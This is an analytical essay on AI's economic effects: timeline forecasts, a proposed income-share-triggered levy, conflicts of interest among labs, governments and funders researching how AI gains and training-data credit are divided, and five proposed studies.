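Forecasts for a broader milestone are much later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines the milestone as AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The median date among superforecasters, who have exceptional records of prediction, was 2047.

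Those answers together imply a chance of about 20% by 2039 and about 40% by 2050. The experts may be too cautious. In the same survey, held in April and May, they expected models to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, but METR measured 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed. The milestone is also so demanding that many people could lose their incomes long before AI reached it. But it leaves out physical work, so nurses and electricians might keep their leverage well after AI had passed it.

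Even a 20% chance by 2039 matters. If voters could no longer claim anything in half of those cases, waiting until then would carry a 10% risk of losing the public's whole share. Acting early would certainly lose about 9% of it, in the example of a levy that slowed growth. Because the expected losses are so close, a country with secure elections could reasonably wait, while one without them would have more reason to act early. Either could do better with a law that took effect only if labour's share of income fell below a set level. Such a law would do little to slow growth before then, though investors would take it into account. Voters would have to pass it and protect it from repeal while they still had the power to do so.

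## Who is placed to work on the question

Anyone drafting such a law would have to choose the level, adjust labour's share for the effects of tariffs and the business cycle, and decide whose income to tax. AI companies and tax authorities each have some of the information this requires, but nobody has all of it. Many of the people who know most could also gain or lose money from these decisions.

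### What each group has, and what might bias it

AI labs have the best evidence on attribution. They know which text each model trained on, what their scaling experiments found, what customers use the model for, and how much profit each kind of use brings in. Anthropic publishes some of its usage data in its Economic Index, but the leading labs keep their training mixtures secret. Labs also have a good reason not to measure how much of a model's value comes from other people's writing, because the writers' lawyers would quote a high estimate in court.

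A lab's interests could bias its job forecasts in either direction. A mild forecast makes new taxes seem unnecessary, while a dramatic one makes the company's shares look more valuable. Anthropic announced $200 million for economic research in June 2026, soon after saying it was moving towards selling shares to the public. Fortune (2026) found few details available at the time. In another Fortune article (2026), DeVaan, a critic who has studied the donations of the ultra-rich, said, "The fox can't guard the henhouse." She wants governments to do their own research.

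Governments could do some of this work better than anyone else. A tax authority can see a person's wages, dividends and capital gains together, and it can demand records that a company would never give a researcher. But it knows very little about what went into a model. A finance ministry also has its own interests. It will tend to prefer taxes that are easy to collect at home, and if the state owned AI shares, the state would lose money whenever a court made AI companies pay writers.

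Economists have models of growth and taxation that the other groups lack, but several of the best-known ones now work for or advise AI companies. Anton Korinek, whose work on taxes and prices was discussed earlier, is Anthropic's head of transformative AI economic studies, according to NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026). Alex Imas is Director of AGI Economics at Google DeepMind, and OpenAI hires academics part-time as "economists in residence". In *Transformative AI*, a lecture at the Bank of England, Korinek (2026) describes the views as his own and attributes the research to the University of Virginia. Outsiders can check the mathematics in work like his, but it is harder for them to notice which questions were never asked.

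Machine-learning researchers can estimate how much a source of data improves a model, but they usually measure the improvement in benchmark points. Economists want the answer in dollars, and privacy law deals with one person's records at a time. *The Economics of AI Training Data* says that people in these fields rarely talk to one another. Most of the researchers who can see a commercial model's training data work for the company that owns the model.

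Lawyers, unions and collecting societies have spent decades dividing joint income without exact measurements. Journalists at the French newspaper *Le Monde* used their union's bargaining power to win 25% of the newspaper's AI licensing revenue. Such an arrangement is unusual, since only 7 of the 24 large data deals listed in *The Economics of AI Training Data* pay the people who created the data. But a union bargains for its members, so a deal that benefits staff journalists may leave out freelancers. A collecting society that keeps a commission gains from any rule that sends more money through it.

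Foundations and newly rich AI staff could fund this work. *You're Going to Own a Piece of AI* (Diamandis, 2026) describes a Public Benefit Fund that would start with 5% of Anthropic's shares, if stockholders approve. Diamandis estimates that the fund, the founders' pledges and the matching of employees' gifts will together direct about 20% of the company to the public good, or $200 billion for every $1 trillion Anthropic is worth. A charity that kept those shares would lose money if its own research persuaded governments to tax AI companies heavily.

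### Work under way

The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation, held the September 2025 conference that led to the volume edited by Agrawal and colleagues. The Sloan Foundation and Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI, fund the NBER initiative that supported the conference. Going by the editors' summaries, four of the sixteen papers deal mainly with who gains or loses income, and none deals mainly with dividing credit among data, compute and labour. Of the four, Athey and Scott Morton write about market power, Restrepo about wages, and Korinek and Lockwood about taxes. Manning and Aguirre count 7.2 million American workers, many of them in clerical jobs, whose work is highly exposed to AI and who would find it hard to adapt. The NBER's guidelines also rule out policy recommendations.

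The Anthropic Institute, a research group inside the company, has since published scenarios for how income might divide. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the years to 2030 under three sets of assumptions, without assigning them probabilities. In the mildest scenario, GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would have been without AI, and in the middle one it is 8.3% higher. When the researchers surveyed 10,980 American adults and put the median answers into the model, the result was close to the middle scenario.

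In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, and GDP is 32% higher than it would have been without AI. Nearly one in five cognitive workers, such as managers, professionals and office staff, is unemployed. Labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. If the economy would have produced 100 without AI, it now produces 132, and workers as a group receive 59 of that instead of 60. Owners receive nearly the whole gain, which raises their income by about 80%. Compared with an economy without AI, wages are 11.5% lower in cognitive jobs and 34% higher in all others.

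The model can't show which owners would gain, because it doesn't distinguish compute from other capital. It also leaves out advances in robotics, which is the main reason it stops at 2030. Both simplifications are reasonable in a short-run model of jobs, but they exclude much of what Trammell and Patel argue about.

Epoch AI has more detailed figures on compute. Its *GATE* (2025) model links investment in chips to the tasks AI can perform, and those tasks to output and savings. Trammell and Ho's ranking of ways to share control of capital is also Epoch AI's work. Much of the group's economics is about other questions, though, such as an October 2026 report in its *Economic impact of AI* on how badly a disruption to chip supplies would hurt China and the United States.

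Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists about $48 million in donations since 2022 from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, including $22.7 million in October 2026. That money supports all of Epoch AI's research, not just its economics. The group has worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and it invests some of its funds in AI and chip companies. It discloses these ties and makes no policy recommendations.

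The Windfall Trust began as a project of the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from advanced technology, which started turning it into a separate organisation in late 2024, according to the institute's *The Windfall Trust*. The original aim was to create a fund that would belong to everyone on earth. Under Adrian Brown, who spent two decades working on government and technology, the Trust has become what CSIS's *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown* calls a "policy accelerator". It publishes a newsletter on AI economics and a collection of policy proposals, and it runs working groups in several countries. OpenAI, one of the companies whose profits the Trust might want to share out, is now paying to expand those groups.

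RadicalxChange concentrates on payment for data, which most of the others leave out. In *Data Dignity*, it campaigns for collective bargaining, so it is a good source of proposals, but somebody else should test whether they work.

Labs also publish policy analysis. *Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), written for Google DeepMind, compares eleven policies by how much they would improve people's welfare, how much say they would give people, how feasible they are, and how well they would work in different futures.

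### Whether the question is neglected

When Patel shared *Capital in the 22nd Century* in December 2025, he wrote that he and Trammell saw no obvious solution to the inequality they expected, and found it "weird how little thought has gone into what to do about it". An older exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum supports his point. A user who asked *What work has been done on the post-AGI distribution of wealth?* already knew of the Windfall Clause report, three papers and several posts. The replies added little more than a competition for imagined futures, an essay and a cryptocurrency project by Sam Altman, and some World Bank research.

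Patel's remark was a little out of date, since the NBER conference had taken place three months earlier. In July 2026, more than 200 economists, executives and researchers signed an open letter urging policymakers to prioritize research on AI's economic effects, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026). Signing a letter takes little effort, so funding is better evidence.

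The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, has the biggest programme specifically about AI and the economy. Siddarth and Zaremba, in *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, say it will study whether AI's value goes to workers, firms, customers, governments or owners of capital, and will explore trials of public wealth funds and new taxes. One of the five research areas of Anthropic's $200 million fund is building workers' stakes in AI-driven growth "before disruption arrives", according to the company's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026). Humanity AI, a coalition that includes the Ford and Mellon foundations, is larger than either programme, but The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* lists its priorities as democracy, education, artists, work and personal security.

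OpenAI has chosen 14 smaller projects to fund. The projects in its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) include a study of how Europe's gains from AI are divided, a comparison of ways to spread ownership, and an analysis of taxes by the Tax Foundation, an American think tank. Results are due in 2027.

| Programme | Money promised | Part mainly about who gets AI's gains |
|---|---|---|
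| Humanity AI | $500 million over five years | None of five priorities |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million to begin with | One of three areas |
| Anthropic's research fund | $200 million | One of five areas |
| OpenAI's grants | $1 million, plus up to $1 million of free AI use | Four of 14 projects |

If the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic split their promised money equally among their funding areas, about $123 million would go to this question. Anthropic spent that much on compute roughly every 28 hours in the third quarter of 2026. It would still be a large sum for a field so small a few years ago that one forum post could list nearly all of it. But neither funder has done more than promise the money, and they may not split it equally.

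Donors who worry about AI's dangers have mostly funded other work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* recommends $34 million in grants from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. Its published list doesn't include the Windfall Trust, Epoch AI or RadicalxChange, though they may not have applied. The fund gave Epoch AI $646,000 in 2026. The 2025 list does include $2 million for the AI Futures Project, whose *Plan A* scenario has a dividend for citizens.

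Distribution as a whole is therefore no longer neglected, although two AI companies and a foundation tied to one of them supply much of the new money. Attribution is still neglected. None of the sixteen NBER papers covers it, and among OpenAI's 14 projects only the comparison of ownership models comes close, because it covers sharing income from intellectual property. *The Economics of AI Training Data* likewise criticizes economists for studying what AI does to jobs and productivity much more than what goes into making it.

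Governments' work is harder to count. Windfall Trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* says relatively few policymakers are seriously considering AI's economic effects, but the Trust depends on donors who believe this.

### Five studies that could start now

A university group could measure how much credit each source of text deserves. It would sort public text into ten groups, such as forums, news and textbooks, and train a small model on every combination. This would take about 1,000 training runs, or $1 million if each costs $1,000, and would give the exact Shapley value of each group in benchmark points. A lab could then let an outside auditor convert the points into dollars, using the lab's private records of which tasks customers pay for. The lab could also repeat a few combinations with larger models to see whether the shares change. The results would help contributors decide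 how to divide a payment for data, but not how large the payment should be.

A tax authority could trace who ultimately earns income from AI spending. Brazil and Chile would be good places to start, because businesses there file electronic invoices that record what one firm pays another. Researchers would link those invoices to payroll and ownership records, then calculate how much of each dollar spent on AI goes to local workers, local owners and foreign companies. Countries that import AI could then estimate how much a levy could raise. The United States has no value-added tax, so it would need a special survey of AI companies and their suppliers.

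Brynjolfsson and colleagues could work with a lab to test whether pay falls towards the cost of AI. They have payroll records, and a lab could calculate what it costs for its models to do a bookkeeper's or receptionist's usual tasks. It would be most useful to compare that cost with the pay of new hires, including bonuses, which the current records leave out. Because the lab would have an interest in the result, both sides should publish the method before seeing any data and agree to release whatever they find.

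Public-finance economists outside the labs could find out which owners gain in the Anthropic Institute's scenarios. They could divide the capital in those scenarios into compute, other equipment and land, using Epoch AI's data on chips, and assign each kind to households using the Federal Reserve's surveys of wealth. They could then compare what a consumption tax, a capital tax and a 5% public stake would raise in each scenario. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) already addresses the government's side of the problem. Most of the data is public, so economists could probably do this work within a year.

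A collecting society could test whether paying for data produces more of it. Suppose it recruited 2,000 specialist writers and offered half of them, chosen at random, a payment each time an AI system used their new work in an answer. After a year, independent editors who didn't know which writers had received the offer would compare how much original material each group had published. The society would need an AI company's records of its answers, and about $1 million if the 1,000 writers offered payment earned an average of $1,000 each. A foundation that owns no AI shares would be the best funder.
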